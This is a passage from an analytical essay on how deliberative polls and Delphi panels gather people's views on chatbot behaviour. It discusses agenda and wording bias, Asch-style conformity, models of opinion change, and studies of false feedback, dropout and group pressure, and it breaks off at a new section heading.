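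The forum had some protection against a sponsor's influence. Stanford directed the design and published the control group's results, including those that weaken the forum's findings. An advisory committee checked the briefing and supplied many of the experts. But a balanced briefing only helps with the questions on the agenda. The published proposals cover topics such as disclosure, personal data, sources, offensive jokes and romance. None mentions children or whether Meta should be bound by the results. Meta says only that it will periodically report how each forum affects its decisions.

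The wording of a proposal can also favour an answer. All three proposals on past conversations gave the purpose as "to offer the best user experience", and none mentioned a drawback. Support for using past conversations without notice fell despite this wording, which makes the fall more convincing. The high support for the other two proposals is harder to interpret, because the wording may have contributed to it.

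Two proposals about users' freedom show how much wording can matter. After the event, about 37 per cent of participants in each country agreed that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romantic relationships. The other proposal would have let all users, informed or not, interact with chatbots in any way they wanted "within legal bounds". It had the support of 42 to 64 per cent, even though it would allow every legal use that the first proposal allows. A sponsor could therefore quote whichever result suited its position on romantic chatbots.

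Sharing a forum among six companies reduces the influence of any one of them, but they may all prefer to avoid the same questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future of AI Agents* describes its topics as questions that "the AI industry is considering". Outside organisations did review the briefing for balance, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, which also advised the forum.

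Organisers can also take the agenda from a public document. In October 2025, the Stanford lab held a poll on the proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Legislators had already written and debated these proposals, so no company could leave out the awkward ones. The Colorado sample is small, so its results have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The law also does not cover what a chatbot should say.

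## Why can the same shift towards the group be either learning or conformity?

After a Delphi round or a deliberative poll, the organisers know how far each answer moved but rarely why. A panellist who goes from 3 to 5 may have learned something or may have wanted to stop disagreeing with the group, and the data look the same either way. Social psychologists drew this distinction between learning and conformity in the 1950s. Mathematical models of opinion change help to explain why the size of a shift can't show which one occurred, and what other evidence might.

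### Informational and normative influence

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) defines informational influence as accepting what someone else says "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is going along with what others expect, for instance to win their approval or avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but people can also repeat a group's opinion without believing it, or learn from an opponent without any wish to agree.

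Solomon Asch's experiments with lines are the standard example of public agreement without private belief. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reports results for 123 male students, each placed in a group whose other members were secretly working for the experimenter. The group members took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and on 12 of the 18 trials everyone else named the same wrong line. The students answered wrongly on 36.8 per cent of those trials, while people who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group's wrong answer.

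Another 14 students heard the majority's answers but wrote down their own, and the error rate fell to 12.5 per cent. The majority's answers were equally good evidence in this version, so much of the original effect probably came from having to disagree aloud. The remaining errors didn't necessarily come from treating the majority's answers as evidence, because all but one of the 14 assumed the experimenter would compare their sheet with those answers.

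Asch's interviews only partly fit the standard reading. One student who gave in eight times said that the majority's answers still looked wrong to him, but that he might be "alienating a few people" by disagreeing. Another, who gave in ten times, said he didn't mind disagreeing but thought the others were more accurate: "Often mine still looked best, but I figured they were right." *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* suggests that most of the conformity in Asch's experiment came from people treating the others' answers as evidence. That is hard to reconcile with students making fewer errors when they wrote their answers, but only 14 students did so, which is too few to rule it out.

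Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's procedure to separate the two influences. Students who faced three accomplices and answered aloud averaged 7.08 errors out of a possible 24. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons averaged 5.92, still far more than people who judge alone. Many of them hadn't realised that their answers were anonymous, so full anonymity might have made a bigger difference. In a third version, also with partitions, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the five most accurate of 20 groups, and the average rose to 12.47. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the rise to normative influence, partly because seven of the 15 students in this version mentioned feeling an obligation to the others.

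This last result is harder to interpret than they allow. Every wrong answer counted against the group, so a student who trusted his own eyes could have helped the group most by contradicting the others. The prize also gave everyone a reason to look carefully, which may have made the others' answers seem more reliable. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about tying annotators' pay to the group's result, as in the sarcasm study, where a lone dissenter could cost the others a bonus.

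The group swayed students much less if they wrote down their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. Behind the partitions, writing it on an unsigned sheet that nobody collected cut errors from 5.92 to 1.37. Delphi panellists have similar protection, since they all answer once before they see a summary. But Deutsch and Gerard count loyalty to one's own earlier answer as a normative influence too, so a panellist who never changes their answer has not necessarily weighed the arguments.

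### Deferring to a majority that is probably right

The two influences don't correspond exactly to genuine revision and conformity. Someone who moves to avoid standing out is conforming, while someone who moves because they accept an argument is genuinely revising their view. It is harder to classify someone like Asch's ten-error student, who hears no argument but defers to the majority because he thinks it is probably right.

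Someone who defers to the group on a factual question has genuinely changed their mind if they have grounds for thinking the others reliable. They have accepted a reason for the new answer and would give the same answer alone. But that reason concerns the panel's reliability, so their new answer adds no evidence about the subject. If three people defer to six others, the organisers have nine sincere answers but only six people's judgement in favour.

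### Three models of one shift

Suppose Cleo gave the antidepressant schedule a 3, then learns from a summary that the other eight panellists all gave it a 7. She moves to 5. Suppose also, for now, that there is a correct rating everyone is trying to estimate.

In a **Bayesian** model, Cleo treats the other ratings as evidence and weighs them against her own judgement:

new rating = (p × a + q × m) / (p + q)

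Here *a* is her own first rating, *m* is the others' rating, and *p* and *q* are the precisions she assigns to them. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors, so a source whose errors are typically half as large has four times the precision. If she considers her own judgement and the panel's equally precise, her new rating is (3 + 7) / 2 = 5.

Even within this model, Cleo's answer of 5 has several explanations. If she thought that each of the others was as reliable as she is and had judged independently, *q* would be eight times *p* and she would move to (3 + 8 × 7) / 9, or about 6.6. By stopping at 5, she gives the other eight people's combined judgement only as much weight as her own. She might suspect that they all relied on the same source, or she might be overconfident.

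The **DeGroot** model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, has people move a fixed fraction of the way towards one another in every round:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Person *i*'s rating in round *t* is xᵢ(t), and wᵢⱼ is the weight that *i* puts on person *j*. Each person's weights, including the weight on themselves, add up to 1. If Cleo puts a weight of ½ on herself and 1/16 on each of the others, whose ratings average 7, her rating moves from 3 to ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5.

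Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended this model in the 1990s so that people stay attached to where they began. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) gives the **Friedkin-Johnsen** formula as

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

where xᵢ(0) is the person's initial opinion and λᵢ is their susceptibility to influence, from 0 to 1. Someone with a λ of 0 never moves, and if everyone has a λ of 1 the formula reduces to DeGroot's. If Cleo has a λ of ½ and spreads her weights equally over the other eight, she again moves to 5.

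A further round separates the models only partly. Suppose the others repeat their 7 and give no new reasons:

| Model | Start | After one summary | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeGroot | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A Bayesian who has already taken the 7s into account has no reason to count them again. Under the DeGroot formula, Cleo would halve her remaining distance from 7 each round, moving on evidence she has already used. If a panellist kept moving while the summaries stayed the same, the organisers would have some reason to suspect pressure. But the Friedkin-Johnsen formula gives exactly the same ratings as the Bayesian one, however many rounds the organisers run.

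The same shift can be either, depending on whether the numbers stand for the opinions people hold or only the ones they express. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the initial opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model as an innate opinion that stays fixed, while the opinion a person expresses changes under the influence of others. On that reading, Cleo expresses a 5 but still holds a 3, whereas in the Bayesian model Cleo comes to hold a 5. The formulas don't specify a motive, so a λ of ½ could describe trust as easily as fear of disapproval.

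The Friedkin-Johnsen model also describes panels that stop moving before they agree. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the ratings at which such a group settles. In the symbols used here, they are

x(∞) = (I − ΛW)⁻¹ (I − Λ) x(0)

where *W* is the table of weights, Λ is a table with everyone's λ on the diagonal, and *I* is the identity matrix. The result holds if everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and people keep some attachment to their first opinion. Take two people who start at 3 and 7, each with a λ of ½ and all their weight on the other. They settle at about 4.3 and 5.7. The gap has shrunk by two-thirds and then stays put, so the organisers would record stability and partial convergence. Neither person need have heard a good argument.

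### Where the predictions part

To tell the explanations apart, organisers have to change something other than the number of rounds. The table shows what three versions of Cleo would do. The first moves towards the group only when she accepts an argument, the second trusts the panel's judgement, and the third wants to fit in.

| What changes | Accepts arguments | Trusts the panel | Wants to fit in |
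|---|---|---|---|
| The summary has ratings but no reasons | Stays at 3 | Moves | Moves |
| The ratings come with weak reasons | Moves little or not at all | Moves less, if the panel now looks careless | Moves just as far |
| Others can see who gave each rating | No difference | No difference | Moves further |
| She answers later and alone | Keeps her new rating | Keeps her new rating | Goes back towards 3 |
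| She judges a new case alone | Changes her answer where the argument applies | Changes it if she expects the panel to disagree with her | Keeps her old view |

If Cleo moves after seeing the numbers without any reasons, that rules out only the first explanation. The quality of the reasons is more revealing. Suppose the eight comments all cite the same newspaper article. If Cleo is learning from the others, their comments now count as one independent judgement instead of eight, so Cleo moves to 5 rather than 6.6. If Cleo wants to fit in, the shared source makes no difference, because eight people still disagree.

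**Anonymity** should not affect how far a Bayesian moves towards the group unless it changes the evidence. If it does, a Bayesian would probably move less in public, since answers given in front of others may be less candid and deserve less trust. Moving further in public than in private is therefore a fairly good sign of normative influence. The review *Majority rules* cites several experiments in which private answers seem less prone to this influence. Finding no difference is less informative, because participants may not believe that their answers are private, as Asch discovered and Deutsch and Gerard did too.

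**A later answer** given alone separates private belief from public agreement. According to the textbook *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance and lasting change. But this test can't show whether Cleo accepted an argument or trusted the panel, because either change would last. It can also be wrong in either direction. She may repeat a 5 out of loyalty to her last answer, or drift back to 3 because she has forgotten a good argument. Organisers still need a control group that answers twice, as in a deliberative poll.

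**New cases** are the best test of whether Cleo accepted an argument. If she accepts Ines's point about the danger of stopping overnight, she should also raise her rating of a schedule for coming off sleeping pills that cause withdrawal symptoms, but not of one for a drug that people can safely stop in a day. If she merely trusts the panel, she may conclude that it is more permissive than she is and raise both ratings. As long as the panel has never discussed the new cases, it would be hard for her to raise only the first rating without having understood the argument.

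The fact that unsure panellists move furthest doesn't show whether they are learning or conforming, because both explanations predict it. Deutsch and Gerard expected people who were unsure of their own judgement to be more open to both kinds of influence. Their students made an average of 2.60 errors per series when the experimenter removed the lines before anyone answered, compared with 2.20 when the lines stayed in view. A Bayesian who was less confident in her own judgement would also move further towards the group, because her *p* would be lower.

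In a laboratory, experimenters can control how much each person knows. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* gives the example of a medical assistant who follows a senior physician, either because the physician is an expert or because they are in charge. It also describes Schöbel and colleagues' method for measuring how people weigh public advice against private signals. If the experimenters know how reliable the advice and the signals are, they can calculate how far a Bayesian should shift towards the advice. They couldn't do this for Cleo, because nobody knows how reliable she or the panel is on antidepressant schedules.

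### Why false feedback moves a Bayesian too

Some researchers show participants an invented group answer to see whether they move towards it. Any such movement seems like conformity, since the participants can't have learned anything true from an invented answer.

But the Bayesian formula uses the rating Cleo sees, whether or not it is real. If the organisers tell her that the others gave a 7 when they gave a 3, and she has no reason to doubt it, she still moves to 5. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the summary is fake and therefore worthless, she moves to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. Deutsch and Gerard give a similar example: someone who judges one line to be longer, and then hears that a supposedly infallible instrument gives a different result, may well change their mind, even though they have no reason to seek the instrument's approval. A broken instrument would have the same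 effect until somebody noticed the fault.

False feedback can therefore show that other people's answers caused the movement, but not why participants gave those answers any weight. Telling participants afterwards that the feedback was false helps only a little, because Cleo would go back to 3 whether she had trusted the answers or conformed to them. If she had trusted them, her evidence would be gone, and if she had conformed, there would be no majority left to join.

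### Are other people's preferences evidence?

So far, Cleo's question has had a correct answer. Many questions about chatbots don't obviously have one, and there is a simple argument that on such questions nobody can learn from bare ratings:

1. To learn from other people's answers is to treat them as evidence about whatever the question asks.
2. A question about Cleo's preferences asks what Cleo wants or values.
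3. The other panellists' answers report what they want or value.
4. What they want is no evidence of what Cleo wants.
5. So if Cleo changes a stated preference after seeing only their preferences, she hasn't learned anything about it, and something else must explain the change.

In the Bayesian formula, *q* would be 0 and Cleo would stay at 3. If the argument is right, any shift after seeing only the group's median would be suspect on a question of taste or value, but not on a question of fact. Psychologists have traditionally held a similar view, which *Modulating the Activity of vmPFC Regulates Informational Social Conformity* summarises. On this view, informational influence predominates when a question has a correct answer, and normative influence predominates when it is about what is preferable or proper. The paper adds that recent research often finds the two hard to separate.

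The argument doesn't apply to reasons. If Cleo's preference rests on a factual belief, such as her assumption that a refusal would send users to their doctor, a reason to doubt that belief can change her preference without any pressure.

Premise 4 is too strong. People don't always know what they want, especially on questions they have never considered, and the preferences of similar people are some evidence of what they would want on reflection. A diner who has never tried either of two dishes can sensibly ask a friend with the same tastes. Unstable ratings, like those in the PRISM data, suggest that many first answers are guesses about what the person would want. But this evidence is weaker when the other people are less similar, so a panel chosen for its variety of backgrounds is a poor source of it. It also gives someone like Ada little reason to change her answer, because she already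 knows what she thinks about companies practising medicine.

Premise 2 is often false of the questions developers ask. A rating for acceptability mixes values with predictions about what users will do, and other panellists' ratings can be evidence about the predictions. Some philosophers also hold that moral questions have correct answers, in which case other people's moral judgements could be evidence about those answers. The annotator's role matters too, as Coyne's three models imply. Someone who stands in for the designers can treat a colleague's label as evidence of what the designers want, even on a matter of taste. Developers could avoid some of this confusion by asking separately what users will probably do and what the chatbot should do.

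A different reply is that Cleo may have a good reason to move even if she has learned nothing. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981). *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, 2012) explains and assesses it. The arithmetic is DeGroot's, but the weights now represent respect for each person's judgement. Everyone averages the group's opinions using these weights, then averages the results, and repeats this until they agree. Lehrer and Wagner argue that anyone who admits to having some respect for the others' judgement must do this to be consistent, because "refusing to aggregate is equivalent to assigning everyone else a weight of zero".

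Martini and colleagues see some sense in this but find it unconvincing for factual questions. It is uncomfortable to say "the answer is 3, but someone I trust on such matters says 7". Moving towards the other person's answer relieves the discomfort, but so does trusting them less. Respect also gives no reason to prefer the ordinary average of 3 and 7, which is 5, over the geometric average, which is about 4.6. Repeating the process also counts the same evidence again, which is why the DeGroot row in the table above drifts away from the Bayesian one.

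Repeated rounds also give more influence to people who are stubborn. Suppose Cleo starts at 3 and Gita at 7. In each round, Cleo gives equal weight to her own position and Gita's, while Gita gives 90 per cent of the weight to her own. They eventually agree on about 6.3, because Gita's starting point has five times as much influence on the result as Cleo's. On a factual question, that makes sense only if Gita is the better judge.

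Martini and colleagues think the model works better for preferences. The weights can then represent how much each person cares about satisfying the others, and repeated averaging makes sense because people who still differ still want to agree. If a friend insists on a Thai restaurant, her stubbornness may be a sign that she is a vegetarian or has a strong preference, and a considerate companion would give way. But they admit she may also be stubborn because she doesn't care what anyone else wants.

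This is a good answer to the suggestion in the argument that a shift without learning must be bad, because a person can fully accept consideration for a friend as a reason. But the friends have to eat in the same place, whereas nine panellists can submit nine different ratings and leave the developer to combine them. If panellists first adjust their ratings out of consideration, the majority's view counts twice, once when the dissenters adjust and again when the developer combines the ratings. In the video-game example, four considerate dissenters would turn a six-to-four split into a unanimous vote, and the developer would train the chatbot on agreement that came only from politeness.

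Martini and colleagues separate consensus, in which people adopt the group's answer as their own, from compromise, in which they accept a procedure and keep their opinions. Ada could accept that the chatbot will provide the schedule and still think it deserves a 2. The questionnaire has only one box, so she has to choose between reporting her own view and reporting what she accepts, and a 5 might be her attempt to report both. Organisers could give her two boxes, one for her own view and one for the panel decision she would accept.

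## What makes Delphi panellists change their answers?

Researchers have studied why panellists change their answers by varying what panellists see between rounds. They have sent out false summaries, added or removed reasons, shown panellists the ratings of one group or of several, and reminded them of their own earlier answers. In some experiments the questions had known answers, so the researchers could check whether the changes were improvements. In others, panellists set priorities, which is closer to deciding how a chatbot should behave, but the researchers had no known answers to check the changes against.

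### False summaries

In 1971, Cyphert and Gant gave panellists an altered summary of the group's answers, and others soon did the same. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, counts three experiments with invented feedback. In all three, the average answer in the next round moved towards the invented feedback. OBrien concludes that organisers can use a Delphi to guide opinion as well as to collect it.

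Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer describe a test of false feedback in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book. A class of 21 people studying transport planning rated nine goals for a new transport link from 1 to 9. One goal was to keep construction and running costs low. After the first round, the organisers replaced the histogram for that goal with a false one that had a much lower average. They chose this goal because the class largely agreed about it and would be surprised by the false result. The false histogram came without comments, so it gave no argument for a lower rating.

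In round two, some people moved towards the false average. The tally of ratings for this goal changed by 38 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for each of the other eight goals. The class then saw the true histogram for round two, and most of the movement disappeared in round three. Scheibe and colleagues thought that a slight downward shift remained as an after-effect. The average fell by 0.28, from 6.14 in the first round to 5.86 in the fourth. But the average for another goal, which received honest feedback, changed by 0.90 over the same rounds, so a fall of 0.28 could have happened without the false feedback.

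The experiment is fairly good evidence that the supposed ratings of classmates changed people's answers. Like all experiments with false feedback, though, it can't show whether people changed their answers to conform or because they trusted the group.

A questionnaire at the end gives a better clue. People whose round-three ratings most often matched the most common answer were less likely to say that they had learned from the feedback, and they were less satisfied with the results. One would expect the opposite if learning had changed their answers. Scheibe and colleagues feared that anonymity might have encouraged people to "capitulate, but only on paper" while keeping their original views. The questionnaire result is only a hint, because it comes from 21 people and is one of many correlations. The pace may have added to the problem, since the class completed its first three rating rounds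 in a single two-hour session, which left little time to write down reasons.

O'Brien mentions two studies in which the convergence between rounds faded over time. Panellists may never have accepted their new answers, or they may have forgotten the good arguments that persuaded them. He also lists 19 studies that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones, and 13 found no difference. That is weak evidence about Delphi, because anonymity matters most when people know that their answer differs from everyone else's, and people answering an ordinary questionnaire don't see the other answers.

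### Numbers, reasons and facts

If panellists change their answers because they are learning, useful information should move them more than being told where they stand in the group. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested both kinds of feedback on 20 general-knowledge questions. Telling people their percentile, meaning how their answer ranked within the group, improved the group's accuracy no more than giving them the median and quartiles of the group's answers. When people received a relevant fact along with the median and quartiles, more of them changed their answers, and the group became significantly more accurate.

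In a forecasting experiment, Rowe and Wright (1996) found that panellists changed their answers less after reading reasons than after seeing statistics. When they did change after reading reasons, their new answers tended to be more accurate. A plausible explanation is that a median influences everyone whose answer is far from it, while a reason influences only the people who accept it.

In a randomised experiment within a working Delphi in 2016, Meijering and Tobi gave some panellists only reasons and others both reasons and statistics. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, report that both groups changed their opinions to a similar degree, but that the panellists who received only reasons agreed less with one another afterwards. The statistics apparently affected where people moved rather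 than how much. Someone who finds a colleague's comment convincing can raise a rating by one point or by four, and can use the median to decide where to stop.

An organiser should therefore show the median if the aim is to pass the panel's consensus threshold, but would do better to withhold it for a round to find out whether the reasons convinced anyone. If Dev on the fictional antidepressant panel had seen the pharmacist's argument without the median, his new rating would be better evidence of what he thought of the argument.

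### Do the less accurate panellists move more?

Supporters of Delphi use what they call the theory of errors to explain how it could improve accuracy. According to this theory, panellists who know the answer keep it, while those who are guessing change theirs, so the group's answer gradually shifts towards the truth. Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment supports part of this theory, because the panellists who were more accurate at the start changed their answers less.

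Movement towards the median doesn't by itself make the median more accurate, however. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people estimate it at 40, 60, 80, 100 and 110. If only the two lowest move halfway to the median of 80, giving 60 and 70, the mean improves from 78 to 84 but the median stays at 80. The median improves only if someone crosses it or the person in the middle moves. If that person reads the reasoning behind the estimate of 100 and goes up to 95, the median also rises to 95.

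A panel can therefore narrow its range a lot without getting much closer to the truth. Scheibe and colleagues report that Dalkey's team found a form of "over consensus", in which a panel converges too quickly and its average error grows relative to the spread of its answers. For example, if the spread halves while the error falls by only a tenth, the panel looks much more certain than it should.

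In several studies, panellists who changed their minds tended to join the majority. One of these, *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, 2011), examined whether the method improves forecasts or only makes forecasters agree. Joining the majority improves a forecast when the majority is right and worsens it when the majority is wrong, as happened to some groups that discussed chess puzzles.

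Laboratory results of this kind may not carry over to a full Delphi. Rowe and Wright point out that experimenters often simplify the method, for instance by asking for a single number and leaving out the written justification of extreme answers. Those justifications are the part of the feedback most likely to change someone's answer for a good reason.

### When no answer is correct

The theory of errors can't be applied to a question of priorities, because there is no correct answer to measure accuracy against. Researchers can say that panellists further from the centre moved more, but not that less accurate ones did. In the transport exercise, the further people were from the most common rating, the more likely they were to move towards it. About 15 per cent of those who had already chosen that rating also changed their answer. Some of the movement from the extremes was probably regression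 to the mean rather than an effect of the feedback.

Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, looked at whether value judgements behave like factual estimates. Two groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles listed and rated the things they considered important to higher education and to the quality of life. The ratings mostly had a single peak and were roughly bell-shaped. Guesses about a single true value often have this shape, but so do people's heights, and the average height is no more correct than any other. The shape therefore doesn't show that the average rating is the best estimate of how much something matters.

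Experiments on priorities therefore come closest to a developer's problem. Most of the recent ones come from health research, where panels of patients and professionals decide what clinical trials should measure.

### Whose ratings do panellists see?

Brookes and colleagues ran randomised trials inside three such Delphis. One panel chose the outcomes that all trials of bowel-cancer surgery should measure, and another did the same for breast reconstruction. The third chose what surgeons should tell patients before surgery for oesophageal cancer. Participants rated each item from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential). In round two, everyone saw their own earlier ratings. Half also saw a summary of ratings from their own group (patients or professionals), and the other half saw separate summaries from both groups. Between 165 and 259 people on each panel returned the second questionnaire.

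Seeing both groups' ratings did not make people change their answers more often. They changed about half of their ratings either way, except for the professionals on the oesophageal panel, who changed more than three-quarters. The summaries did affect whether patients and professionals ended up agreeing about which items to keep:

| Panel | Agreement after seeing own group only | Agreement after seeing both groups |
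|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Cancer of the oesophagus | 65% | 78% |

Panellists were randomly assigned to see different summaries, so these differences are better evidence that feedback has an effect than a simple comparison of two rounds would be. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because its two percentages cover different sets of items (29 and 51).

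Other figures suggest a smaller effect. In the bowel-cancer panel, the standard deviation of ratings fell from 2.25 to 1.73 among people who saw both groups' summaries, and from 2.07 to 1.73 among people who saw only their own group's. The first fall was larger because those people's ratings started further apart. Brookes and colleagues also compared second-round ratings item by item, in 240 tests across the three panels. Feedback made a statistically significant difference in 21 of them, when chance alone would produce about 12.

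Patients may not have followed the professionals on every item. In round one, patients rated passing blood at 7 on average and professionals rated it at 5. In round two, 55 per cent of the patients who saw both averages called it essential, compared with 79 per cent of those who saw only the patients' average. That looks like deference, or like learning from people who have seen more cases. But professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed during surgery higher than patients did (8 against 7), and patients who saw both averages were less likely to call it essential than those who saw only the patients' average (56 per cent against 74). Some patients may have moved away from the professionals' view, but with just over 40 patients in each group, the 18-point gap could easily be chance.

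None of the three trials had a group that answered again without feedback, so it is impossible to say how many ratings changed because panellists saw other people's answers and how many would have changed anyway, as ratings do when annotators relabel the same items alone.

Brookes and colleagues recommend showing panellists each group's ratings separately. This is useful even if it doesn't raise agreement, because a single median depends on how many people the organisers invited from each group. If a panel on chatbots had twelve doctors and four patients, the overall median would mostly reflect the doctors' views. Separate medians would at least let the patients see whether the doctors disagreed with them.

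### The reasons panellists give

*Are patients and health care professionals influenced by each other's opinions* (MacLennan, Lam and Williamson, 2015) describes a similar trial within a Delphi on prostate cancer, with 118 patients and 56 clinicians in the first round. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three feedback strategies. They asked participants why they had changed their scores, which most Delphi studies don't do.

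Fish and colleagues (2020), in *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change*, studied the reasons participants gave for changing their ratings in three Delphis, on anal, gastric and prostate cancer. Whenever participants moved a rating from one level of importance to another, the software invited them to explain the change in their own words. Four researchers then sorted the explanations.

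Vicarious thinking, or considering a question from someone else's position, was one of the main reasons panellists in the study changed their answers. For example, a patient who never had a particular side effect might raise its rating on realising how much it matters to people who have. Even a summary without reasons could prompt this kind of genuine revision, because a surprising number can make someone wonder what other people have been through. So panellists who change their answers after seeing only statistics aren't always conforming, even on questions of values.

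The explanations are still self-reports, and participants did not have to give one. Someone who changed their answer to avoid standing out may not realise it, and is unlikely to say so if they do. "I thought about other patients" is also a more respectable reason to give than "most people disagreed with me". Fish and colleagues add that the time between rounds and the format of the feedback may influence how participants think about their answers, and they recommend that researchers report both.

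### How large a majority pulls people in?

In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) analysed a much larger set of answers, from five Delphis on the assessment and treatment of schizophrenia. Each panel came from one profession, such as psychiatry or nursing. Of the 777 experts who completed the first round, 628 completed the other two. The experts judged whether each of 160 to 184 aspects of patients' lives and functioning was relevant, saw what percentage of the panel had called it relevant, and judged it again.

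Of more than 107,000 judgements, 88.8 per cent did not change, and half of the experts changed fewer than 8 per cent of theirs. The yes-or-no format probably contributed to this, because it doesn't allow the one-point adjustments possible on a nine-point scale. The experts also saw their own previous answers, and Barrios and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Meijering and Tobi (2018) that links such reminders to less change. Reminders prevent accidental changes by people who have forgotten their answers, but they also make it easy to repeat an answer without thinking, as the pre-filled survey did in the 272-expert study of AI risks.

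Barrios and colleagues found that the percentage of panellists calling an item relevant usually rose in the next round if it was already at least 75 per cent, and usually fell if it was lower. They attribute both changes to feedback and recommend 75 per cent as a consensus threshold.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because they measured only agreement that an item was relevant. A fall in support from 60 to 52 per cent does mean the panel is more divided, but a fall from 30 to 20 per cent means it is more united in favour of leaving the item out. Some of what they reported as a loss of consensus was therefore probably an increase in agreement that items should be left out.

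The turning point may also be specific to this task. The organisers had told the experts to keep the final list as short as possible while covering patients' needs. Barrios and colleagues suggest that this encouraged people to give up on items with lukewarm support. Experts who did so would have been trying to shorten the list, not necessarily judging the item less important. A panel told to leave nothing out might have behaved differently at 60 per cent.

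The effect of a large majority was also weaker than the switching rates suggest. On items above the 75 per cent line, experts who had disagreed with the majority switched sides about 46 per cent of the time, while those who had agreed with it switched only about 4 per cent of the time. But because many more experts were in the majority, 5.5 per cent of all answers on these items moved to the majority position and 3.7 per cent moved away from it, a net gain of less than two percentage points. Random fluctuation could account for the rest of the switching.

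The imbalance was larger below the line, where 13.7 per cent of answers appear to have changed from relevant to not relevant and 6.2 per cent the other way. The strongest effect in these Delphis may therefore have been that people abandoned items that only some of their colleagues supported. This gives developers a reason to worry about minority concerns. If 40 per cent of a panel thinks a chatbot should watch for signs of a rare drug reaction, that share could fall in the next round even if nobody has argued against the idea.

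Barrios and colleagues reported no significant effect of age, experience, profession or region on who changed their answers, but five of the eight statistical models in their table are significant. None of the models explains more than about 7 per cent of the variation. Social workers, for instance, were about 16 percentage points more likely than psychiatrists to keep backing an item with lukewarm support. But the study had only 36 social workers, and their list of items was different, so the difference may not come from their profession. Earlier studies have produced mixed results on whether people with more expertise change their answers less. In the transport exercise, the number of answers people felt highly confident about was not significantly related to how far they moved. People who thought beforehand that their ideas matched those of the rest of the class changed somewhat more in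 the second round.

### When dissenters leave

Agreement can also rise when nobody changes their answer. Suppose 50 panellists vote on whether a chatbot may give the antidepressant schedule, and the consensus threshold is 75 per cent. In round one, 35 say yes and 15 say no. Before round two, two supporters and six opponents drop out, and everyone who remains votes as before. Support rises from 70 per cent to about 79 per cent, which is above the threshold.

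| | Yes | No | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Dropped out | 2 | 6 | |
| Round two | 33 | 9 | 79% |

The panel has passed the threshold even though no one was persuaded. It has also kept 84 per cent of its members, which most organisers would consider a good result. If there is a third round, the nine remaining opponents will read that 79 per cent of the panel disagrees with them, and some may then change their votes or leave as well.

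In the trials by Brookes and colleagues, between 11 and 26 per cent of participants did not return for round two, and they cite earlier research in which people with minority opinions were more likely to drop out. Some older Delphis lost far more people. O'Brien mentions one that lost about 80 per cent of its panel and two with return rates of about 30 per cent. With that much dropout, the final round may mostly reflect the views of people patient enough to finish.

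Random assignment doesn't fully solve the problem. If one kind of summary annoys dissenters more than another, more of them will leave that half of the trial, and the people who remain will seem to have been more easily persuaded. Brookes and colleagues checked for this and found similar dropout rates in both halves, but the people who left one half could still have held different opinions from those who left the other.

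Organisers can detect this kind of false consensus with two simple calculations. The first compares the rounds using only the people who answered both, as Barrios and colleagues did. In the example, the same 33 of those 42 people (79 per cent) said yes in both rounds, but this shows only that opinion was stable among those who stayed. The second calculation also counts the people who left, using their last known answers, to show whether the original panel agreed. That gives 35 out of 50, or 70 per cent, which is below the panel's threshold.

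## Do deliberative polls change minds through reasons or through group pressure?

Participants in a deliberative poll never see a running median, but they spend hours talking to one another and can usually tell which way their group leans. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this is a danger because people's opinions tend to become more extreme when they discuss an issue with others on the same side, a pattern he calls the law of group polarisation.

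The usual explanations are the informational and normative influences described earlier. If nine people in a group of 13 favour the antidepressant schedule, the discussion will probably contain more reasons for it than against it, so the group could become more favourable even if everyone listened carefully and nobody felt pressure. Some members may also adopt a more extreme view because they want to be on the popular side. Either way, the result depends on who happened to be in the group, so a developer who used it would be training a chatbot partly on the effects of chance.

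### Twenty-one polls and 372 small groups

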